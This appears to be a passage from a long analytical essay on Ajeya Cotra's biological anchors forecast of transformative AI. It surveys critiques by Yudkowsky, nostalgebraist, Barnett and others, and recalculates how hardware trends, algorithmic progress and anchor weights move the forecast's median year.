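Karnofsky replied the same month that most of the essay attacked an assumption Cotra had not made, namely that transformative AI would come from the deep learning methods of 2020. She had argued that by the time somebody could afford this route, it or a cheaper one might well have produced transformative AI. This bounding argument answers the complaint that the first transformative system will probably work differently. But Karnofsky also quoted a passage in which Cotra calls her probabilities a "rough central estimate" of when TAI will arrive, because other considerations pointed in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky was therefore entitled to attack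 them as a central estimate.

An upper bound also depends on the expensive route working. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to such a network would be a strong contender for transformative AI, especially with decades of further innovation. He noted that Yudkowsky's essay spent little time on this disagreement.

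He said he would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if there were no better measure and AI improved steadily as it used more power. AI would also have to reach insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and begin to manage vision and speech within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He implied that computation had roughly this record and power did not. The reply is good because it replaces an argument about what people don't know with a pattern they can check, though checking it requires judging when a program is as capable as an insect.

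He also couldn't see how evolution's total could be irrelevant if people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. A commenter calculated how much such a ceiling could matter. If someone knows only that the requirement lies somewhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude, each order gets about 5% of the probability, compared with 2.5% if the ceiling were 40 orders away. With effective compute growing by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, as in Cotra's model, the chance of reaching the requirement each year would be 2% with the lower ceiling and 1% with the higher one. Another commenter objected that although programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster, saving many orders of magnitude takes a different kind of algorithm, and the computation the old one needed doesn't indicate how much the new one will need.

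Karnofsky thought the earlier forecasts had done well. He compared Moravec's with the common view in 1988 that human-level AI was nowhere near. If it arrived around 2060, as Karnofsky expected, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 would have been closer than the common view, and on Yudkowsky's shorter timelines it would look better still. Against Platt's law, Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was 40 years away and that people he knew had read the same report and arrived at 15 or less.

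He also doubted that a new approach would replace deep learning by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and the field had probably changed methods more often before 2012 because it was making less progress. In 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* supported this view. Alexander found that the relation between computation and performance had mostly held and that no change as large as Yudkowsky seemed to predict had occurred. But he thought Yudkowsky's argument was sound in one respect, which was that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or, if it didn't, because somebody found something better.

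Karnofsky conceded that if someone expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, Cotra's report gives them no positive reason to change their mind. This settles a complaint that takes up much of Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky had recently met someone who seemed puzzled that he didn't move towards Open Philanthropy's views in proportion to his uncertainty about his own. He replied that a more spread-out forecast is not always a humbler one. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away is very spread out, but it amounts to about 99% confidence that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

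### When rough guesses multiply well

The dispute resumed in February 2026, when an essay on LessWrong attacked Alexander's partial defence of the model. Alexander had blamed the late date mainly on one badly estimated growth rate. The essay argued that Cotra had gone wrong earlier, by using a method suited to a different sort of problem.

A Fermi estimate breaks an unknown quantity into factors that a person can guess and then multiplies the guesses. The essay uses this method to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States. If 300 million people each buy a car every five years, each sale takes two hours, and each dealership has ten salespeople working 2,000 hours a year, there should be 6,000 dealerships, but the true number is about 60,000.

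If five errors of a factor of two all pointed the same way, the combined error would be a factor of 32. The method usually does better than that because errors in different directions partly cancel. A factor of two is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so five independent errors of that size typically add up to √5 × 0.30, or 0.67 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 4.7 (the essay gives 4.6).

If instead four factors are off by two and one is off by a thousand, the typical error is a factor of about 1,150, nearly all of it from the one bad guess. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, an error of 4.7 moves Cotra's date by less than two years, and an error of 1,150 moves it by nearly eight. A forecast can therefore tolerate one guess that is off by a thousand, but the essay argues that nothing limits the error when the forecaster doesn't understand what the factor depends on.

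Cotra averaged over several anchors rather than relying on a single chain of guesses. The essay describes two situations in which averaging helps. In the first, two methods measure the same thing with different errors. For example, one researcher might estimate the benefit of malaria nets from population studies, while another multiplies the number of nets in use by the cases each prevents. In the second, a forecaster is unsure which of several realistic possibilities will happen, such as which malaria drug the United Nations will distribute. The anchors are meant to be possibilities of the second kind, so averaging over them helps only if whoever listed them knew enough to list realistic ones.

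The author took the evolution anchor as a sign that Cotra's guesses had no grounding. Almost all of the anchor's total computation comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems had no obvious bearing on how people evolved. Alexander had replied that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. The author compares this reply to defending an economist whose forecast of 2.5% growth includes a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends the economy and a 10% chance that aliens multiply it. Even if the two cancel, a prime minister would stop trusting the rest of the forecast.

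The author admits that the comparison is hyperbolic. It is unfair to the evolution figure as an upper bound, because counting too many worms doesn't make an upper bound wrong. But Cotra also gave 10% of her weight to a distribution centred on that figure, and a total that includes a great deal of irrelevant computation may be a poor estimate of the true requirement even if it is a safe maximum.

According to the essay, later events supported Yudkowsky on method as well as on the date. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. Much of the recent progress had come from test-time compute, or letting a model work for longer before it answers. Alexander knew about this but thought it too small a change to count as a new approach. A commenter on the essay agreed with him, arguing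 that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

### The gap between nature and engineering

The neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and they depend especially on a roughly correct estimate of how much more computation an artificial system needs than a brain to do the same work. Cotra compares natural and artificial devices, assuming that at any given time engineering trails nature by a roughly constant factor across domains.

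*Open Thread 422* (2026) reprints a comment by David Schneider-Joseph about where Cotra's number came from. Before other adjustments, she had put artificial systems 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included solar panels, dialysis machines (which she compared with kidneys), and the energy efficiency of the V100 chip. Most of them had nothing to do with the machine learning algorithms of 2020. Schneider-Joseph observed that she would have got much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

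The year in which someone makes a biological comparison, such as one based on the efficiency of a kidney, matters because the model treats the result as the requirement for 2020 methods and lets algorithms improve from there. If someone had made the same comparison in 2000, with algorithms halving the requirement every 2.5 years, the requirement would have fallen 256-fold by 2020, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. That change of date alone would bring the forecast forward by about six years, ignoring the ceilings on algorithmic progress.

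Cotra also compared AI directly with animals. DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she considered it about as impressive as a honeybee. *Biological Anchors* asks which abilities that judgment is based on.

The most careful assessment of the assumption comes from someone who defends the model. In December 2025 a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group that Open Philanthropy funded, discussed it under a post by Yudkowsky, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025). He called the argument "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense, since nothing about how kidneys or brains work suggests a common gap, and the written support was an eight-page document. He listed what would make him believe it much more:

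- a fixed rule for choosing what to measure, clear enough that somebody else could apply it
- a reason for comparing the size of a brain with the size of a network, rather than the computation each uses in learning
- more examples, with more precise numbers
- the same comparison for earlier dates such as 1950 and 2000, to see whether the gap was similar across domains then too
- a theory of why the gap should be constant, and a check that Cotra's use of it fits the theory

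The theory might be that evolution and human engineers both fall far short of the best possible designs. Their performance would then depend mostly on the power of their search and only slightly on what they are designing. As he noted, for the gap between them to be the same across domains at every date, engineers must also progress at similar rates in each domain. That seems doubtful, because computation became about a trillion times cheaper in 75 years and it is hard to think of any measure on which dialysis machines improved as much.

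He still thought the model, though flawed, was better than any other way people had tried to predict timelines. The realistic alternative was to guess from how far away AI felt and how fast the field was moving, and he thought Cotra's argument should count for more than that. This style of reasoning had also "kinda sorta" worked when people tried it on cases with known answers.

Another commenter objected that an improbable hypothesis doesn't become probable by being the most fully worked out, so adding one should hardly change a person's overall forecast. The former CHAI researcher accepted the principle but gave the framework a medium probability of being a good way to think about the subject, with many details likely to change. The case for updating on the model depends on that probability, which is itself a judgement without the evidence he listed.

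### What the audience would accept

If the inputs were so loosely tied to evidence, something else may have influenced the choice of them. In 2021, after learning how Cotra had set the rate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky said he had been wondering which adjustable inputs let the model arrive so exactly at thirty years. In his 2025 post, he said he believed that long timelines and low estimates of the risk had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding, and that it had promoted them over saner views. He blamed Cotra less than the people he thought had selected and rewarded forecasters with her opinions, and he asked insiders to prove him wrong.

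The replies confirmed some of this. The former CHAI researcher, who had known something of the organisation's internal views, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised them in 2020. Someone else recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the part about danger. Some of these people were therefore unwilling to say in public what they thought, but not because they wanted to look respectable. Another commenter said that the funder of a grant to MIRI had considered amounts from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest partly for the signal it sent.

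The replies under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* mostly disputed Yudkowsky's view that the 30-year median determined Open Philanthropy's funding. One commenter's impression was that most of the AI safety funding went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk, because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, which Karnofsky had called important to the priority he gave the subject. The former CHAI researcher remembered his frustration when someone at Open Philanthropy wouldn't give him an opinion because the funder didn't want grantees to adopt its views. Yudkowsky still suspected that researchers knew what their funder wanted to hear, but he did not estimate how much this had changed their work.

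None of this shows that anyone's expectations influenced Cotra's forecast. The claim that they did is an inference, made most fully by a commenter on Alexander's 2026 article. The commenter argued that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. In 2022 she shortened her timelines, as others around her were doing, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. The commenter did not accuse her of deceit, noted that her update came before ChatGPT's release caused the largest shift in opinion, and conceded that the hypothesis was hard to disprove.

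Alexander took the idea seriously but came to believe it less. He said Cotra had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom in choosing the input that caused the most error, and even rounding it the other way would have given a date that was much too late. The commenter replied that her 2022 update had moved the forecast earlier through several other changes, so she must have had freedom elsewhere.

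Cotra's acknowledgment to Filan, when they discussed her trust in efficient markets, shows that other inputs could have produced an earlier date, but not why she chose the ones she did. An early draft showing that she changed an input after seeing the date would be direct evidence of pressure, but nobody in these exchanges produced one.

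## The case that growth rates decided the date

Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement, and so did most of her critics. Some readers thought the trends in hardware prices, algorithms and budgets, which she had researched much less, affected the forecast more than the anchors did.

### Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought the forecast depended on how far the price of computation would fall, a trend loosely known as Moore's law. As *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises the argument, the model is a wrapper around the assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. If it does, somebody will eventually have enough computation to do almost anything, even rerun animal evolution. To test this, nostalgebraist varied the limit on hardware progress and recorded the probability of TAI by 2100.

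| Total improvement in computation per dollar | Orders of magnitude | Probability of TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% |
| 864-fold | 2.9 | 52% |
| 86,400-fold | 4.9 | 66% |
| 8.6-million-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 6.9 | 78% |

The second row combines a factor of 144 from conventional improvements to chips with a factor of six from anything beyond them. For Cotra's forecast, the second factor would have to be 60,000. Her total is slightly more than the six orders of magnitude she got by halving the past 75 years of progress.

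The programmer Dan Luu repeated some of these figures in an appendix to an essay on futurists' predictions, but he mistook 34% for the result after a 144-fold improvement, when it was the result with no improvement. On his reading, a further sixfold improvement added 18 percentage points, while the next 10,000-fold improvement added only 26. He called this nonsense and said that anyone who fed such a model an input they had no good intuition about had "basically picked a random number that happens to be 80%".

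Christiano, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, pointed out the mistake. The first 18 points come from a factor of 864, and each order of magnitude in the table adds six or seven points, which is expected because the model spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude. Another reader passed the correction on to Luu, who corrected the essay.

Christiano also disputed the larger claim. He argued that seven orders of magnitude is a lot of uncertainty for one input, since physics limits how good computers can get and ordinary extrapolation limits how bad they are likely to be. The change also makes much less difference over the next 10 or 20 years. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a 144-fold improvement takes 18 years, so a model that stops hardware progress there gives the same forecast as Cotra's until 2038. The limit on Moore's law therefore hardly affects a forecast for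 2036, the year Open Philanthropy had asked about, although it matters a great deal to one for 2100.

Alexander never fully understood nostalgebraist's objection. He thought continued hardware progress was a background assumption, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. But a meteor strike is very unlikely, whereas nobody knows whether computers will improve by another seven orders of magnitude. The forecast's probability of transformative AI by 2100 changes by 44 percentage points depending on whether they do.

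Even with no hardware progress, the model gives 34%. nostalgebraist attributed this to "just algorithmic progress", but budgets presumably contribute too. By 2100, Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP would be about $2.2 trillion, enough to buy 2e29 FLOP at 2020 prices, or several hundred thousand times GPT-3's training computation. Better algorithms would multiply this by a hundred or more.

### Trends without a range

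Matthew Barnett made a more general complaint in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* in February 2022. The report gave no ranges for the trends, so Cotra's uncertainty about them did not affect the final curve. Barnett thought a curve that included this uncertainty would be too wide to teach people much. Before 2020 he had believed that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his mind.

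Alexander quotes Hobbhahn making a similar criticism. He suggests that if Cotra had used ranges, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified the trends as crucial, and her curve would have given more probability to very early dates. Her actual curve gave less than 10% to timelines as short as the median view of early 2026.

Barnett expected a corrected curve to be later as well as wider. One analysis found that the price of computing had halved only every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and progress in supercomputers had slowed too. He blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power and so could run faster. Cotra had given more weight to the older, faster trend because it had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware. Barnett thought there was only about a 20% chance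 that progress would speed up again and stay fast for decades.

One reply was that a wider curve has more probability at both ends, so if Barnett was right about the missing uncertainty, he should have raised his estimate of the probability of TAI by 2030. Specialised chips and lower-precision arithmetic could also make AI computation cheaper even if computation in general improved slowly.

A commenter who worked in the chip industry saw a different limit in the cost of factories. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, and world GDP was about $85 trillion. At those rates, a single factory would cost 1% of world GDP by about 2047 and all of it by about 2080. Newer factories produce more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady, but this stops helping once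 the industry can't afford to build one.

Later figures support Barnett on the rate of hardware progress, but they also show that Cotra started from too low a level. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites an Epoch estimate of 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar for the most cost-effective chips, about ten times what Cotra had forecast for 2025. The same article gives a trend of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, so the price per FLOP halves every three years.

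Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the reasons Cotra gave in 2022 for raising her starting level. She had based it on an older chip when a newer one was two to three times as powerful. She had also used rental prices when large companies paid a half or a third as much, and had assumed that training used a third of a chip's capacity when a half was becoming normal. Together these corrections raise the starting level by a factor of 6 to 14. In her model, a tenfold increase shifts the forecast date by about two and a half years.

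Hadshar's main experiment gives better evidence that the trends matter. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on existential risks, about 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) answered questions related to Cotra's inputs. They expected prices to halve every 4.1 years and the largest training budget to double only every 8.4 years. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model without changing the anchors or weights. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending made the largest difference.

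A change of 40 years looks surprisingly large, given that the superforecasters' three rates add up to 0.30 orders of magnitude a year against Cotra's 0.4. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years. But she limited the total improvement in algorithms to two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long horizon and five for evolution. At the superforecasters' rate, algorithms would reach the limit of three orders of magnitude in 16 years, and combined growth would then fall to 0.11 orders of magnitude a year.

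The experiment shows only how far the trends can move the date when the compute requirement stays the same, and it does not make 2090 a credible date. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch's estimates had passed that figure by 2023. The superforecasters also did not accept the model. They gave TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%.

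### Ten times a year

Effective compute grew much faster than Cotra or the superforecasters had expected. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. In February 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch's measurements. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from physical computation and 3.0 from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had assumed about 1.3 for algorithms. Alexander concluded that they had been close on budgets and hardware prices, but had ignored the trend towards longer training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

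He also says the two forecasters expected total yearly growth of 3.6. But Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 give only about 2.5, and Crox put Davidson's original model at about the same figure.

The spending surge that Cotra expected before 2025 does not explain the difference. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP, and she expected a billion dollars to buy 4e26 FLOP in 2025, which is more than fourfold growth a year in physical computation alone. Alexander most likely repeated Epoch's 3.6 for physical computation by mistake. If so, the forecasters underestimated yearly growth by a factor of more than four, rather than the three his article implies.

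Of the model's four main components, Cotra had "spent the least time" on algorithmic progress. Besides the study of image classifiers, she knew of a result for optimisation software, whose time to solve a standard set of problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years. She also had Christiano's summary of a 2013 survey of six fields, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

She chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested, partly because a transformative model might require separate progress in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. But the adjustment explains only part of the error, because without it the 16-month halving time for image classifiers would still have given growth of only 1.7-fold a year.

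Alexander explains the rest by saying that the study measured progress on an easy task. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the simple ways to match a 2012 image classifier, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. The study itself found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, measured something closer to what Cotra needed. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, close to the 3.0 in Crox's comparison. But the 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, algorithms would improve only 1.5-fold a year, barely faster than under the two-year halving time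 Cotra used for the medium-horizon anchor. The central estimate supports Alexander's diagnosis, but the size of the error is much less certain than a figure of 3.0 suggests.

Until 2025, almost all of the forecast's error came from algorithms. If GPT-3's training computation had grown 3.6-fold a year, it would have reached 1.8e26 FLOP in 2025, slightly less than half of Cotra's figure of 4e26. Over the same five years, algorithms become 243 times more efficient if they improve threefold a year, but only about four times more efficient if they improve 1.3-fold a year.

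### Years per order of magnitude

The table below gives the year somebody could afford each anchor's median requirement under two sets of assumptions. The first uses Cotra's inputs, including her limits on budgets and algorithms and her separate halving times for each anchor. The second starts from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020 and multiplies effective compute by 10.7 every year, with no limits.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Year with Cotra's inputs | Year with 10.7-fold growth |
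|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 1e32 | 2038 | 2028 |
| Genome | 1e33 | 2041 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2044 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 1e37 | 2055 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2078 or after 2100 | 2037 |

Evolution has two dates in the third column because the result depends on when hardware stops improving. Somebody could afford the median in about 2078 if computation per dollar improves by nearly seven orders of magnitude, as in nostalgebraist's figures, but not until after 2100 if it improves by only six. The real spreadsheet would give somewhat later dates, since its trends slow gradually before they reach their limits.

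If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains three orders of magnitude in about three years. With Cotra's inputs, the same gain takes about eight years while budgets are growing quickly, about 12 after budgets reach their cap, and longer once algorithms stop improving. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put the median for the neural-network anchors between 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP, depending on the effective horizon length. Moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the forecast date by about seven years at the faster rate and by 18 to 28 years at Cotra's rates.

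Horizon length made more difference to the 2020 forecast than it would at the observed growth rate. With Cotra's inputs, it took 11 years to cross the gap between the medium-horizon and long-horizon medians, compared with two years at the faster observed rate. Alexander argued that the differences between horizon lengths hardly register when the total distance is 12 orders of magnitude, and at the observed rate he is largely right.

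Faster growth in algorithms and budgets would not alone have repaired her forecast, because she limited both. In the medium-horizon calculation, algorithms reach their limit of three orders of magnitude of improvement by 2040, and budgets reach theirs, 1% of GDP, in about 2042. Hardware and economic growth then close the remaining gap by 2044. If algorithms and budgets grow at the observed rates, they reach the same limits earlier, but hardware still does not become cheap enough until 2044. The short-horizon date moves from 2038 to about 2033, but the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution dates do not change. For more than half of the weight in her mixture, nostalgebraist was therefore right that Moore's law set the date.

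Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress now look worse than her assumed rate. A threefold yearly gain adds up to a factor of about 730 over the six years to 2026. Cotra capped the gain by 2100 at a factor of 100 for the short-horizon anchor and 1,000 for the medium one. If she had removed the limit, entered a rate of 3.0 and changed nothing else, the medium-horizon date would have been about 2032. Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. This is true only if the correction covers the limit as well as the rate.

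Crox's recalculation supports the emphasis on growth rates less than Alexander's summary suggests. Davidson's model predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. Epoch's growth rates alone moved this to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. This assumption lowered the computation required for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, which alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average across several scenarios was about 2030. On its own, Crox's lower estimate of the computation required moved the date by about eight years, compared with about six for the faster growth rates.

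### If growth slows down

Growth of 10.7-fold a year may not last. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Reaching that figure from GPT-3's training computation takes growth of about 3.8-fold a year, so physical computation could keep its recent pace until then. Electricity would probably be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. Going further would take new power plants, fast connections between distant data centres and many more chip factories.

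Money is another constraint. Cotra expected the budget for the largest training run to grow only 1.4-fold a year after 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. These growth rates are not quite comparable with Cotra's, because a company's total also covers experiments and serving customers. But if Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will pass Cotra's cap of 1% of American GDP around the end of 2027.

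A forecaster can treat the date of the slowdown as uncertain instead of choosing one growth rate, and doing so would also answer part of Barnett's complaint. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* took this approach, simulating 10,000 paths in which fast growth eventually slowed to a trend like Moore's law. Its median for the largest training run in 2025 was about 8e25 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

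If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and then by Cotra's 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it would reach about 6e33 FLOP in 2030, the medium-horizon median in 2032, the long-horizon median in 2038 and the evolution median in 2048. The gap between the medium and long horizons would be six years instead of two, or ten years if growth slowed to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. The choice of anchor therefore still matters to anyone who expects growth to slow before TAI arrives.

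## How far the anchor weights move the median

The anchor weights determine how many orders of magnitude there are to cross, each of which takes a number of years that depends on growth rates. Cotra told Filan that hardly anyone had objected to an anchor's position or spread. Her critics instead said that the lifetime anchor's compute would be enough, or that nothing less than the evolution anchor's would be. Views that extreme can move the median by decades, but the weights people entered into her model moved it much less.

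### How the anchors combine

To draw one compute requirement from the mixture, a computer picks an anchor at random in proportion to the weights, then picks a value from that anchor's distribution. About 5 draws in 100 use the lifetime anchor, 20 use the short-horizon anchor, and so on. The probability that the requirement is no more than *x* FLOP is therefore

*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₆*F*₆(*x*)

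where *w*₁ is the first anchor's weight and *F*₁(*x*) is the probability of a requirement no higher than *x* if that anchor is the right one. The median is the *x* at which *F*(*x*) reaches 50%. The 10% that Cotra reserved for "none of these" never adds anything to the sum.

Cotra did not average the anchors' values, although *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the result as a weighted average. A weighted average of the six medians would be about 1e40 FLOP, because the evolution anchor's median, 1e41 FLOP, is ten thousand times the next largest and would determine almost all of the average.

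A mixture's median depends on how much probability lies on each side of it, and hardly at all on how far away that probability is. For example, raising the evolution anchor from 1e41 to 1e45 FLOP would delay Cotra's median by only a few months, because nearly all of that anchor's probability lies above the median either way.

Adding up the weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, gives a rough median. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors total 35% (5%, 20% and 10%). Half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%, so if the anchors did not overlap, the median would fall at the centre of that anchor, 3e34 FLOP. The weights above it also total 35% (15% for the long horizon, 10% for evolution and 10% for "none of these").

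Epoch AI's summary gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%. With those weights, the cumulative probability is only 45% at the same point, and reaching the median requires another 5 of the medium-horizon anchor's 30 percentage points. That anchor spreads its probability evenly over three orders of magnitude of horizon length, so those 5 points correspond to half an order of magnitude, and the median rises to 1e35.

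### Keeping only one anchor

Alexander claimed in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one would "barely change" the model's estimates. This should be true of the median, because 35% of the weight lies on each side of the medium-horizon anchor.

Testing the claim for other parts of the forecast requires assuming how wide each anchor's distribution is. Cotra said she was aiming for roughly five orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction. The calculations below therefore give every anchor a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, which puts 90% of the probability within about five orders of magnitude of the centre. They also use Cotra's trends and her limits on budgets, hardware and algorithms.

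With Cotra's weights, this simplified model gives a 9% chance that somebody can afford to train a transformative model by 2030, 22% by 2036 and 77% by 2100. These figures are close to the 8% for 2030 and 78% for 2100 that Epoch AI reports, and to the 20% for 2036 that Cotra read from her spreadsheet. The median year is 2048, which is a few years too early because the real trends slow gradually before they reach their limits.

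The overlap between anchors raises the median requirement from 3e34 to 1e35 FLOP. Some of the probability in the anchors with lower requirements lies above the centre of the medium-horizon anchor, and less of the probability in those with higher requirements lies below it, because "none of these" has no lower tail. Cotra noticed a related problem with what the weights refer to. If the distribution for the brain-sized network is wide enough, some of its probability lies in the ranges of the lifetime and evolution anchors.

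Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor changes the results as follows:

| | All anchors, Cotra's weights | Medium horizon only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 9% | 5% |
| Chance by 2036 | 22% | 20% |
| Median year | 2048 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2100 | 77% | 90% |

Alexander is roughly right about the median and about 2036, but wrong about the two ends of the forecast. Although the lifetime anchor has only 5% of the weight, it contributes more than a third of the probability of TAI by 2030, so removing it and the short-horizon anchor nearly halves the chance of very early TAI. Removing the evolution anchor and "none of these" eliminates most of the ways TAI could fail to arrive this century.

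### Moving weight between horizons

The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are the natural pair to test, because people who disagree about horizon length can move weight from one to the other. Cotra gives the long-horizon anchor a weight of only 15%, so a test that moves 20 percentage points from it to the short-horizon anchor has to start from Epoch AI's version of the weights.

| Short-horizon weight | Long-horizon weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Median year |
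|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 2e35 | 2049 |
| 25% | 10% | 4e34 | 2046 |
| 35% | 0% | 9e33 | 2044 |

Each ten-point shift in weight lowers the median requirement by about 0.7 orders of magnitude and brings the date forward by two to three years. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, as it did in the early 2020s, the same shift would bring the date forward by about eight months. Assuming a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude instead of three makes little difference, since ten points still move the requirement by 0.7 orders of magnitude or slightly more. Summaries disagree about Cotra's actual weights by five points, which moves the date by a little over a year.

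Shifting ten percentage points of weight from the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor, at the other end of the range, moves the median from 2048 to about 2042 and raises the chance of transformative AI by 2030 from 9% to 15%. Shifting weight between the short and long horizons has a smaller effect because each has substantial probability on both sides of the median.

### What people tried

Cotra checked her forecast against two other weightings, one with equal weight on all the anchors and one with equal weight on the three neural-network anchors and none on the others. She told Filan that both results looked similar to her final forecast, and that she would have been nervous if they had not. When Filan asked whether they were also similar in the early years, which she had said mattered most, she said that the chance within 30 years was similar, but that equal weights for all the anchors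 gave quite different chances within five and ten years.

The checks were almost certain to agree on the median. The medium-horizon anchor is the middle one of the three neural-network anchors, so weighting them equally puts the median at its centre regardless of the other two estimates. With all six anchors at 15%, the three that require the least compute total 45%, and the median again falls within the medium-horizon anchor. This agreement follows from the order of the anchors and gives little reason to trust the particular weights.

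In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander tried a set of weights that reflected his own opinions. He liked the lifetime anchor more than Cotra did and the genome anchor less, so he removed the genome anchor and gave each of the other five 20%. He also made four other changes:

- he cut the maximum budget from 1% of GDP to 0.1%
- he lowered economic growth from 3% a year to 2%
- he shortened the halving time for algorithms to 1.5 years
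- he lengthened the halving time for hardware prices to 3.5 years

Alexander's changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that all of them together "don't really do much". He changed everything at once, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Adding up his weights from the lowest requirement, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors reach 40%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 50%. If the anchors didn't overlap, his median requirement would therefore be the same as Cotra's. With overlap, it is about half an order of magnitude lower. His weights alone would have made the forecast earlier, but his other changes more than offset this. Entering all his changes in the simplified model gives a median of 2064, very close to the spreadsheet's result. Restoring Cotra's weights while keeping his other changes makes the median a few years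 later.

Hobbhahn changed the model more thoroughly in 2022. He said he had collected his disagreements with it before seeing how they changed the forecast, and would have argued for longer timelines if that had been the result. His best guess for when somebody could afford to train a transformative model had a median of about 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 75% by 2052. He also published an aggressive version with a median of about 2032.

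Hobbhahn's best-guess weights contribute little to the 16-year difference between his forecast and Cotra's. He doubled the weight on the lifetime anchor to 10% and almost eliminated the genome anchor, but the three anchors that require the least computation still total 35%, as they do in Cotra's version. Allowing for overlap between the anchors, his weights lower the median requirement by about half an order of magnitude. His assumption about model size matters far more. Cotra's transformative model performs ten times as many FLOP/s as the brain, while Hobbhahn's performs about a third as many, a difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra assumed that the data a model needs grows with roughly the 0.8 power of its parameter count, so the smaller model also needs 1.2 orders of magnitude less data. For the neural-network anchors, the two reductions together lower training computation by 2.7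 orders of magnitude. Hobbhahn also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years.

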